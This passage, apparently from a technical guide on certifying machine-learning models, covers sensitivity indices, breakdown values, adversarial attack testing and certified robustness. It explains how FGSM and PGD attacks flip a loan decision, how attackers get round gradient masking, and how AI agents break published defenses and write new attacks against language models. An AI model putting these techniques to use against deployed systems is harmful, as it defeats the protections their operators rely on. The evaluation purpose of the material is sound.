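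Drawing realistic combinations avoids such applicants, but the variance then no longer splits in a unique way. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, work through a simple case in which the output is just the first input, Y = X₁, and the model ignores a second input that has correlation ρ with the first. Suppose a score depends only on income, which has a correlation of 0.8 with postcode, coded as the average income of the area. The first-order index is 1 for income and ρ² = 0.64 for postcode, although the model never uses postcode. The total index is 1 − ρ² = 0.36 for income and 0 for postcode. The total index of income is therefore lower than its first-order index, which can't happen with independent inputs.

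Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Postcode gets 0.64 in one set because knowing an applicant's postcode would reveal a lot about the score, and zero in the other because postcode adds nothing once income is known. Neither set divides the variance into shares that add up to 1.

One remedy for correlated inputs is to group them and compute a sensitivity index for each group. This is sound if the groups are independent of each other, but it doesn't separate the effects of inputs within a group, such as income and postcode. Another proposal is to compute four indices for each input: first-order and total, each with and without the effects of correlation. Iooss and Prieur call part of that estimation "rather cumbersome".

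They favor Shapley effects, which borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one after another, and records how much additional variance each explains when its turn comes. The Shapley effect is the average over all possible orders. If income comes first, it explains everything and postcode adds nothing. If postcode comes first, it explains 0.64 and income adds 0.36. The averages are 0.68 for income and 0.32 for postcode. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. (The popular SHAP method applies the same rule to individual predictions instead of variance.)

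Postcode still gets almost a third of the variance, even though the model doesn't use it. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, call this "Shapley's joke" and propose a different rule. Proportional marginal effects weight some orders of the inputs more than others, so an input the model doesn't use always gets zero.

| Measure, with ρ = 0.8 | Income (used) | Postcode (unused) | Sum |
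|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 1 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Shapley effect | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two rules can also disagree about inputs that the model does use. Herin and colleagues consider two almost perfectly correlated inputs, one with a much larger coefficient than the other. The Shapley effects divide their influence about equally, while the proportional rule assigns nearly all of it to the input with the larger coefficient, and no calculation can establish which division is right.

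Herin and colleagues suggest reading the two measures together, which seems sensible for certification. A proportional marginal effect of zero supports the claim that the model doesn't use postcode, but not the claim that its scores are unrelated to postcode. Fairness indices, which apply variance shares to protected attributes, have the same ambiguity. Both measures also require estimates for many subsets of inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional input.

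### Polynomial chaos and image classifiers

Pixels are difficult inputs for sensitivity analysis because an image has tens of thousands of them and neighboring ones are strongly correlated. *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos* (Bahr, Poßner and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using brightness, rotation and tilt as the inputs. It varies these at random for one fixed image and measures how much each contributes to the variation in the classifier's output.

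Their emulator, polynomial chaos, approximates the output by a sum of polynomials chosen so that, under the given input distributions, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the sum. Each term's variance is its squared coefficient times a known constant, so the Sobol indices can be calculated from the coefficients. The risk score f is already in this form, with coefficients 2, 1 and 3. Squaring these and multiplying by the constants 1/3, 1/3 and 1/9 gives the variances 4/3, 1/3 and 1.

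The first classifier was a ResNet18, a standard image network with 11.7 million parameters, trained further on 26,666 photographs of aluminum welds to recognize good welds and five kinds of defect. The sample contained 1,000 combinations of brightness (from zero to twice the original), rotation (up to 30 degrees either way) and tilt (up to 20 degrees). The fitted polynomial had a relative error of 0.057.

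Tilt alone accounted for 37% of the variance, brightness for 17% and rotation for 11%. The interaction between brightness and tilt accounted for 16%, between rotation and tilt for 10%, between brightness and rotation for 3%, and among all three for 6%. The paper's text mistakenly gives brightness and rotation an influence of 0.03 each, which is the figure for their interaction. Adding each alteration's own share to the shares of its interactions gives total indices of about 0.69 for tilt, 0.42 for brightness and 0.30 for rotation. Interactions accounted for about 35% of the variance, which testing one alteration at a time would have missed.

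The second classifier checks whether workers in BMW's factories have fitted the correct emblem to a car. The researchers took 100 real photographs under an adjustable lamp, with rotations up to 180 degrees either way and light levels up to 7,000 lux. Brightness accounted for 23% of the variance, rotation for 37% and their interaction for 40%. These figures are much less certain, because the polynomial's relative error was 0.23. The indices also depend on the range of rotation tested. If emblems in the factory are never more than a few degrees off, the indices describe conditions that won't occur there.

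Bahr and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether indices computed for one image hold for others. A certifier would need to know this, because a tilt that causes classification errors on one weld may be harmless on another.

Another problem is that the polynomial approximates the log-odds of the predicted probability, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 99% to 99.99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 99%. Some of the measured variance may therefore come from changes between high and very high confidence, which would never alter the decision. The method is still useful for finding which conditions to test more thoroughly. For example, a manufacturer could test tilted welds under poor light before spending more time on rotation.

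### Why variance shares can't rule out a rare worst case

A variance is an average, so a very rare event can add almost nothing to it, even if the event is extreme. Suppose the risk score has a third input, c, uniform on [0, 1], and a fault in the model adds 10 to the score whenever c falls in an interval one millionth wide. The score normally runs from −4 to 6, so this jump is as large as its whole range. Yet the fault adds only about 0.0001 to a variance of 8/3, which gives c a Sobol index of about 0.00004. Any screening rule would discard c. A random sample of 10,000 values would miss the interval 99% of the time.

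For an ordinary applicant this fault hardly matters. An attacker who discovers the interval can use it every time.

Even a total index of exactly zero only means that the input makes no difference with probability 1 under the distribution the analyst chose. Variance is also a poor summary of outputs with a long tail or several peaks, as Puy and colleagues note. Some analysts instead use the delta index, which compares whole distributions of the output. Using it changed which input ranked second in Francom and Nachtsheim's example. But the delta index is still an average over typical inputs.

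Engineers who study rare failures use a better approach, described in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026). They replace the output with an indicator that equals 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, then compute the indicator's variance shares. If failure means a score above 6, the index of c rises from 0.00004 to 1, because c alone determines whether the system fails.

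Rare failures are hard to find by random sampling. According to Monteiro and colleagues, estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² random samples, which is 100 million runs for a probability of one in a million. Specialized methods need fewer because they sample more heavily near the failures, but the sensitivity indices still depend on how often failures occur under an assumed distribution. To rule out failures throughout a region, a certifier needs a bound that holds for every input in it. One such bound can be derived from the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the model can magnify a change in its input.

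### Breakdown values

Unlike Sobol indices and gradients, which describe the model itself, a breakdown value describes a conclusion about the model. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) explains that the analyst fixes a conclusion and looks for the weakest assumptions that still support it, given the data. The paper traces the idea of a breakdown point to work by Horowitz and Manski in 1995.

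Suppose the bank requires that the loan model misjudge no more than 10% of applicants, and it misjudges 80 of 1,000 past loans. The model passes with an error rate of 8%, provided the records of who defaulted are correct. In the worst case, every wrong record makes a misjudged loan look correctly judged. It would then take 21 wrong records to push the error rate above 10%, so the breakdown value is 2.1% of the records. If an independent check suggests that about 0.5% are wrong, the model still passes. If the figure could be 3%, the test doesn't establish that the model meets the requirement.

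The test also assumes that future applicants will resemble past ones. Suppose 20% of the tested applicants had short credit histories, and the model misjudged 20% of them and 5% of the others. The overall error rate would pass 10% if the share with short histories rose above a third. Both problems could also occur together: if that share rose to about 27%, just over 1% of wrong records would overturn the result. The line through all such combinations is called a breakdown frontier. It is more informative than two separate breakdown values because each of those is calculated as if the other assumption held exactly.

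The breakdown value has different names in different fields. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as the smallest change in its environment that makes performance unacceptable. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, use a similar definition that covers both corrupted data and changes in the mix of users. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) favors such measures over worst-case error rates, because calculating a worst-case rate requires first deciding how large a shift to allow. This helps a bank that knows what error rate it can tolerate but not how its customers will change, though someone must still judge whether a shift large enough to make performance unacceptable is plausible.

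In studies of cause and effect, the usual worry is an unmeasured confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (2025) uses "sensitivity value" to mean the strength of hidden bias at which a statistical conclusion changes. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a finding that a model breaks a fairness rule. The finding held under the strongest confounding the study tried.

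Analysts can judge whether a hypothetical confounder is plausible by comparing it with factors they measured. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) calculates how strong a confounder must be to reduce an estimated effect to zero. It finds a measured factor with more influence than that, so a hidden one of similar strength is plausible. The calculation uses a conservative assumption about how the confounder's influences on the treatment and the outcome are correlated, and a weaker correlation would produce far less bias.

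## How is resistance to attack tested?

Testers usually measure resistance to attack by attacking the model themselves. They first choose a perturbation set, which is the set of changes to an input that they assume an attacker can make. For each test input, they search this set for a change that makes the model's output wrong. The share of inputs that the model still gets right after this search is its robust accuracy, while its accuracy on unchanged inputs is its clean accuracy.

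Suppose the imaginary bank assumes an applicant can hide up to €200 of debt and overstate their time in the current job by up to six months. In whole euros and months, this gives 201 × 7 = 1,407 versions of each application, and software can score them all. If the decision is the same for all of them, the bank has proved that no alteration in the set works for that applicant.

For images, a common perturbation set lets each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by up to 8. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values and therefore around 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions. The tester can't check them all and can only search for one that the model gets wrong.

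### Searching with gradients

Most searches are guided by local sensitivity, because the gradient shows which small changes would move the output fastest. In the earlier example, the risk score was f = 2a + b + 3ab. If the bank rejects anyone who scores above −0.7, an applicant at a = −0.3 and b = −0.6 is narrowly rejected with a score of −0.66. The perturbation set allows each input to change by up to 0.2.

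The gradient at this point is (0.2, 0.1), so lowering either input should lower the score. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) lowers both in one full step, to a = −0.5 and b = −0.8. But the score there is −0.60, which is worse for the applicant than before, because the slopes change between the two points.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the perturbation set, PGD moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. With steps of 0.05, the slope for b turns negative after the first step, so PGD starts raising b while still lowering a. After six steps it reaches a = −0.5 and b = −0.4, where the score is −0.80 and the bank approves the loan. A tester who ran only FGSM would have recorded this applicant's rejection as secure.

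PGD can also get stuck. From some starting points in the same set, it stops at a score of −0.76, so testers usually repeat it from several random starts. Testers use black-box attacks instead for models built from decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Results are hard to compare if every developer chooses a different attack. Many researchers therefore use AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to rank published image classifiers, and records a lower result when someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model.

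The table shows the leading robust models for three standard image collections. The CIFAR results come from the leaderboard as it stood in April 2026, and the ImageNet result and the last column come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
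| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

An ordinarily trained network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. Most of the models near the top owe their robustness to adversarial training. A well-known adversarially trained model from 2018 reached 44% robust accuracy, and the best model reaches 74%. This is a substantial improvement, but the best model still fails on about a quarter of the images after changes that people would barely notice. Bunzel notes that the newest entry dates from 2024, so progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

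Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on clean (unattacked) inputs. Part of the gap in the table exists because the best ordinary models use different architectures, but when Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same architecture, the robust ones were still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. A bank or hospital using a robust model would therefore make more errors on ordinary cases, even if no one ever attacked the model.

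### Why a failed attack proves little

A failed attack may mean that the model is robust, or that the attack was weak. Suppose the bank rounds debts to the nearest €100 before scoring. As with decision trees, the gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. The test would show perfect resistance, even though an applicant could still cross a rounding point by hiding €60 of debt. Attackers get around this by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

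Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and it misled them for years. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that were later shown to be ineffective. Attack papers typically broke eight to thirteen defenses at once, because breaking just one no longer counted as a contribution. Two defenses from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 keep less than 0.3% accuracy under attack on the RobustBench leaderboard.

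AutoAttack can overstate robustness too. One defense, based on a neural differential equation, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once testers added adversarial images made for a related model. MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% on CIFAR-10 under an attack tailored to it. The ImageNet leader in the table also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so that score may be a few points too high.

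Test results also depend on which perturbations are allowed. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may not resist a large change to a few. *MultiRobustBench*, as summarized in *Auto-ART* (2026), tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing.

Attackers also improve after a model is certified. AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI agents can break published defenses without help. An agent receives a defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can perturb them, and succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 tidier ones written as exercises.

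The agent follows the steps a human expert would take. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the most successful agent on real code got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form. It obtained gradients for 22 of them, made FGSM work on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. The survival of those defenses is therefore not evidence of how well they resist attack.

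The conference version of the same study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports that the agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. The best single model broke 30% of the real defenses. The models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods against language models. The paper argues that any defense should, at a minimum, be tested against attacks developed this way. This seems a reasonable requirement for certifiers, since attackers can use the same agents.

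### From attack results to a statistical claim

Testing an attack on a few hundred inputs can support a limited claim about all similar inputs. If an attack on the loan model never succeeds on 300 randomly drawn applications, we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%. With n inputs and no successes, the limit is roughly 3/n. A single success among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

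This reasoning, the kind the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers, requires a fixed model and independent inputs from the population the model will serve. If the bank retrains the model after a failed test and tries the same 300 applications again, the calculation no longer holds, because the bank has tuned the model to those cases.

A success rate below 1% also applies only to attackers who cannot choose which application to submit. Those who can will look for a vulnerable one.

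### PROSAC: a test over all settings of an attack

An attack has settings, such as the number and size of its steps, and a poor choice of settings can make a fragile model look robust. Guo and Fu (2026) argue in *WMAttack* that weak hand-tuned attacks can lead testers to overestimate the robustness of AI agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the choice of settings part of a statistical test.

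The tester chooses the model, the attack, the maximum size of the perturbation and how to measure that size. For given settings λ, the adversarial risk R(λ) is the probability that the model classifies an input correctly and the attack then causes the model to misclassify it. R* is the largest such risk over all the settings considered.

The definition of safety sets two limits, α on the risk and ζ on the probability of a mistaken pass. A model is (α, ζ)-safe if the tester has declared R* to be at most α, using a procedure that would wrongly pass a model with R* above α with probability at most ζ. The experiments use α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05, so a model that the attack could defeat on more than 10% of inputs would have at most a 5% chance of passing. This guarantee applies to the procedure and doesn't mean that a particular model that passed has a 95% chance of being safe.

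The test starts from the hypothesis that the model is unsafe, meaning that R(λ) exceeds α for at least one choice of settings. The tester attacks n independent inputs and records the observed success rate r. When r is below α, the p-value for those settings is the smaller of two bounds:

p(λ) = min{ exp(−n·h), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ nr) }

h = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))

Here Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n trials that each succeed with probability α. If the attack never succeeds, the formula reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 4.9%, which explains the 1% limit for 300 applications.

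The p-value for the whole test is the largest p(λ) over all settings, and the model passes if that value is at most ζ. The test doesn't need the usual correction for testing many hypotheses, where each extra test is another chance of a false result, because the model has to pass under every choice of settings. If one choice is dangerous, the model can pass only if the test for that choice gives a false result, which happens with probability at most ζ.

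With 1,000 images, a model passes at α = 0.10 only if the strongest attack settings succeed on at most about 80. The margin below 100 allows for chance, but it also means that acceptable models often fail. A model with a true risk of 9% would fail about 85% of the time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they control only mistaken passes, and regard excessive caution as tolerable in a first step towards certification.

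PROSAC searches the settings with Bayesian optimization, because trying every combination would be slow when each one requires attacking the full set of images. After each trial, an algorithm updates its estimate of the p-value across all settings, along with its uncertainty, and next tries the settings where the estimate plus a margin for uncertainty is highest. At the end, it reports the average of the p-values it found. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the proof requires comparing it with a threshold stricter than ζ. That threshold approaches ζ as the number of trials grows, but it also depends on how smoothly the p-value varies with the settings, and a tester would have to assume or estimate that smoothness.

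Feng and colleagues applied the test to nine ImageNet classifiers. Three were vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, and three were ResNets, which build up from small neighborhoods of pixels. The other three were adversarially trained. The attacks included two with access to the model's gradients and two black-box attacks.

The p-values rose as the permitted perturbation grew. Vision transformers had lower p-values than ResNets, so they came closer to passing or passed more easily, and within each family the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Adversarial training generally helped but considerably reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. Attacks with access to gradients were more effective than black-box attacks, even with smaller perturbations. Every model was tested on the same number of images with the same α, so these comparisons reflect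 differences in how often the attacks succeeded.

Risk is defined using only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would have zero risk and pass. Adversarial training may also reduce risk partly by leaving the model with fewer correct answers to lose. A certifier should therefore set a minimum for robust accuracy as well. The 10% risk threshold can still exclude useful models. The CIFAR-10 leader, for example, would fail because it loses 20 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

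PROSAC's guarantee covers only the named attack at the stated perturbation size. A model that passed against a black-box attack could still fail against PGD. Even for the named attack, R* assumes that the attacker uses the same settings on every input. Suppose one choice of settings defeats the model on 7% of images and another on a different 7%. Each rate is below a 10% limit, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 14%. The tester could account for this by defining the attack as the whole sequence of attempts, as AutoAttack does.

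### Random noise

Random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack of the same size. Suppose a model adds up the 3,072 values of a small color image with equal weights. If an attacker shifts every value slightly in the harmful direction, the 3,072 small effects add up. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically only √3,072, or about 55, times the effect of a single shift, so the attack moves the output about 55 times as far as the noise does. For a similar model with five inputs, like the bank's, the factor is only about 2.2. Neural networks are more complicated than a sum, but many of them behave similarly when the changes are small.

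Noise is still the right test for resistance to accidental errors, such as those from faulty sensors or rounding, which is what the AI Act means by robustness. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a simple version that treats the model as a black box. They add normally distributed noise to the numeric inputs, scaled to each input's usual spread, and repeat this many times. From the results they find a level that the model's average squared error stays below with 95% probability, and they plot this level against the amount of noise.

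The error of a network that reads handwritten digits doubled when the noise reached about 15% of an input's standard deviation. A breast cancer classifier's error doubled at 30%. A heart disease classifier's error had not quite doubled at 100%, but it started about eight times as high as the digit network's, so doubling would have meant a much larger increase.

Such comparisons depend heavily on how the results are summarized. Levene and Harris also rank the five data sets they used by the shape of the error curve, ignoring how far the error rises. On that ranking, a small model of cancer death rates is the most robust, although its error doubled with only 5% noise, a lower level than for any of the others. A certifier would do better to specify the largest acceptable error at a stated level of noise.

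## When can a limit on sensitivity prove robustness?

Researchers have three ways to guarantee that nothing in a perturbation set changes a model's decision. They can limit how fast the model's scores change, calculate the range of scores that the whole set can produce, or add random noise to copies of the input and take a vote among the model's decisions. The guarantee is called a certificate, and the size of change it covers is the certified radius. A certificate for one input shows that the model's decision there is stable, but the decision can still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the guarantee holds.

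### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L, changing the input by a distance d changes the list of scores by a distance of at most Ld. Both distances are Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Suppose it is 1.2. The shortest movement that closes the gap lowers the winner by 0.6 and raises the runner-up by 0.6, and its length is √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 1.2/√2, or about 0.85. An input change can't move the scores that far unless Ld is at least 1.2/√2. The decision therefore stays the same for every change shorter than

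certified radius = margin / (√2 L)

The radius is 0.85 with L = 1 but only 0.07 with L = 12. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), stresses how little computation certification takes. A single run of the model gives the margin, so once L is known, every input gets a certificate with almost no extra work.

Finding L is the hard part. A network is a chain of layers, and multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on the network's constant. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1. Three layers with constants of 2, 3 and 2 therefore give the L = 12 above.

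This product is often far too high, because successive layers rarely stretch their inputs most in the same direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and the next doubles the second. The product is 4, but no change to the input grows by more than a factor of 2. These overestimates multiply across the layers of a deep network.

Even an exact L can give a poor certificate, because it is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. The risk score f = 2a + b + 3ab is steepest for the applicant with the largest debts and the shortest history. The gradient there is (5, 4), so L is √41, or about 6.4. The narrowly rejected applicant at a = −0.3 and b = −0.6 scores 0.04 above the cutoff. For a single score with a cutoff, the certified radius is the distance to the cutoff divided by L, or about 0.006 here. The nearest application the bank would approve is about 0.13 away, more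 than twenty times as far.

### Bound propagation

The second method covers one input and its perturbation set instead of the whole input space. Software passes the entire set through the network layer by layer and calculates limits on the output scores. If the predicted class still scores highest at the worst limits, this proves that no perturbation in the set can change the decision.

Take a small network with two inputs, unrelated to the risk score:

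y = relu(a + b) − relu(a − b)

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5, each can change by up to 0.2, and we require y to stay above 0.5. The simplest approach tracks an interval for each quantity. The sum a + b lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and a − b lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Both are positive, so relu doesn't change them, and y must lie between 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8. The lower limit is below 0.5, so this doesn't prove the requirement. That limit combines the smallest a + b with the largest a − b, but no input produces both, because the first needs a = 0.8 and the second needs a = 1.2.

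Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each quantity as a formula in the inputs. Here y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, so y ranges from 0.6 to 1.4. This is the true range, and it proves that the requirement is met.

Linear bounds stop being exact when a relu can switch between on and off. If the inputs can change by up to 0.3, a − b ranges from −0.1 to 1.1. The software then encloses the relu curve between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve and gives a lower limit of 0.35 for y, but the true minimum is 0.4. Intervals would give −0.2. The software can choose the slope of the lower line. A slope of 1 gives an upper limit of 1.6 for y, which is exact, while a slope of 0 gives 2.1.

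### Complete verifiers

If the bounds are inconclusive, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases. In the last example, the cases would be a − b ≥ 0 and a − b < 0. In the first case, y = 2b, which is at least 0.4. In the second, y = a + b, which exceeds 1.4 because a is at least 0.7 and b is larger than a. The minimum is therefore exactly 0.4, so the verifier can prove that y stays above 0.38. The linear bound of 0.35 was too low to prove this.

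A complete verifier always produces a proof or a counterexample if given enough time, but it can take too long because the number of cases can double with every ReLU that might switch. An incomplete verifier doesn't go through all the cases, so it is faster but sometimes returns "unknown".

An unknown result doesn't mean that the model is vulnerable. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a network that reads handwritten digits. A fast verifier proved 14% of the test images robust, and a slower one proved 22%. Using the slower one only where the fast one had failed raised the total to 36% and cut the time from 156 minutes to 72. The total rose partly because the slower verifier often failed to finish its calculation. Attacks showed that at most 48% of the images could be robust, so the true figure lies between 36% and 48%. Relying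 on the fast verifier alone would have seriously underestimated the network's robustness.

Developers of verifiers compare their programs every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs on 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The questions came from 24 benchmarks in the main track, up from 16 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

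The winner, α,β-CROWN, searches for the best slopes for its linear bounds and then splits the cases still unresolved. It answered 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

The 94% overstates how easy verification is, since almost a third of the questions concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Small networks are now manageable. Three programs answered all 186 questions about the 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, although some of these questions originally took days. These questions are about whether a failure exists, which is easier to determine than how often failures occur. On 60 image-classifier questions, most of them chosen to be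 hard, the winner answered only 38. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times, and α,β-CROWN once. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. SobolBox, a low-ranked entry, reports a property as proved based on sampling, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. A certifier should therefore check how a program reaches its results and, ideally, run a second program. The organizers want to eventually require proofs that separate software can check.

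### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify models that are too large for verifiers, because it needs only the model's answers. The software makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes a majority vote of the model's decisions. If the leading class has probability p₁ under this noise and the runner-up has probability p₂,

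certified radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.33 for 0.99. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the leading class has a probability of at least 0.99, so the runner-up has at most 0.01. The radius is then at least 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or 1.16.

This is also a limit on sensitivity. When the input shifts by much less than σ, the new distribution of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change abruptly. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹(p₁) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, no matter how erratic the original model is. For the leading class to lose its majority, Φ⁻¹(p₁) must fall from 2.33 to 0, which takes a shift of at least 2.33σ, or 1.16.

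The software can only estimate p₁ by sampling, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If 299 noisy copies all get the same label, p₁ is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for the 299 loan applications. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 688 copies, all with the same label. Even 100,000 such copies would raise the radius only to about 1.9. More noise also increases the radius but hides details the model needs, so accuracy falls.

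The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original model. If a company certifies the smoothed version but deploys the original to save computing time, the deployed model is uncertified. To use the smoothed loan model, the bank would have to score each applicant hundreds of times with randomly altered incomes and debts, which might be hard to explain to someone it rejects.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) compares the three methods. Smoothing requires running the model many times, but the runs can happen in parallel and need only enough memory to hold the model. Bound propagation needs far more memory and time as models grow. Lipschitz certificates can be ten times faster to compute than smoothing certificates, but they have often covered smaller radii, and they restrict the network's design.

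### A valid bound that certified nothing

A valid bound can still be too loose to be useful. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested models that use electrical recordings of the brain (EEG) to infer which of four movements a person is imagining. Such models could control a wheelchair or a prosthetic limb. The main one, EEGNet, has only 2,484 parameters. Bindra trained and tested it separately for each of nine people and calculated L by multiplying the limits for the individual layers.

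EEGNet's average accuracy was 59.4% on unaltered recordings. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.25, it fell to 33.7%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Yet the study reports that a "Lipschitz-style certificate" passed for all nine people at every budget tested.

This certificate only checked that the model's outputs moved by no more than L, the Lipschitz constant, times the size of the input change. Every model passes that check by definition if L is a valid upper limit. The check doesn't compare the movement with the margin, so it can't show that the decision stays the same. Bindra also ran the proper test, which requires the margin to exceed √2 L times the budget. It certified no recordings at any nonzero budget, the smallest of which was 0.05. At that budget, a recording with a margin of 1.2 would fail if L were above 17, and a product of layer constants can easily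 be that large.

The study's title and summary therefore make certificates look worse than its results do. The only certificate that concerned the model's decisions never passed, so it gave no false assurance. Bindra also attacked two older kinds of decoder, which lost 33 and 24 points at the same budget, but the study doesn't treat them as certified, so those results show only that they are vulnerable too. The danger is that a supplier could truthfully report the first check and a buyer could mistake it for the second. A certifier should always ask what share of test cases the margin test certifies.

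### Networks built to be certified

Researchers who favor Lipschitz certificates accept that the bounds are usually useless for an ordinary network, so they control L while building the network. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one small photo. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but that margin vanished within a distance of about 0.07 from the photo. The network built with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

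A small L doesn't guarantee a large radius. Dividing every score by 12 would reduce L from 12 to 1 but shrink the margin by the same factor, leaving the radius unchanged. Developers therefore also train the network to keep the correct class's score ahead of the others by at least √2 L times the radius they want.

The usual way to get L = 1 is to use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Ordinary training steps would not keep the matrices orthogonal. One remedy is to penalize departures from orthogonality, but this keeps the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Another is to calculate the weights with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, but this slows training.

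In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) change the training steps instead, so that each one moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. Because the steps are small, a short approximation is accurate enough to compute them, and the software corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the data. They also replace convolutions, which combine neighboring pixels, with simple shifts of features between neighboring positions. With these changes they trained networks of up to 2 billion parameters, whereas earlier networks of this type for ImageNet had fewer than 100 million. The 1-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for an earlier network with 86 million parameters.

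The table compares their results with those of CNN-7, a smaller type of network that its developers trained to suit bound propagation and then checked with α,β-CROWN. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network | Images | Permitted change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 for each value | 83.54% | 66.04% |
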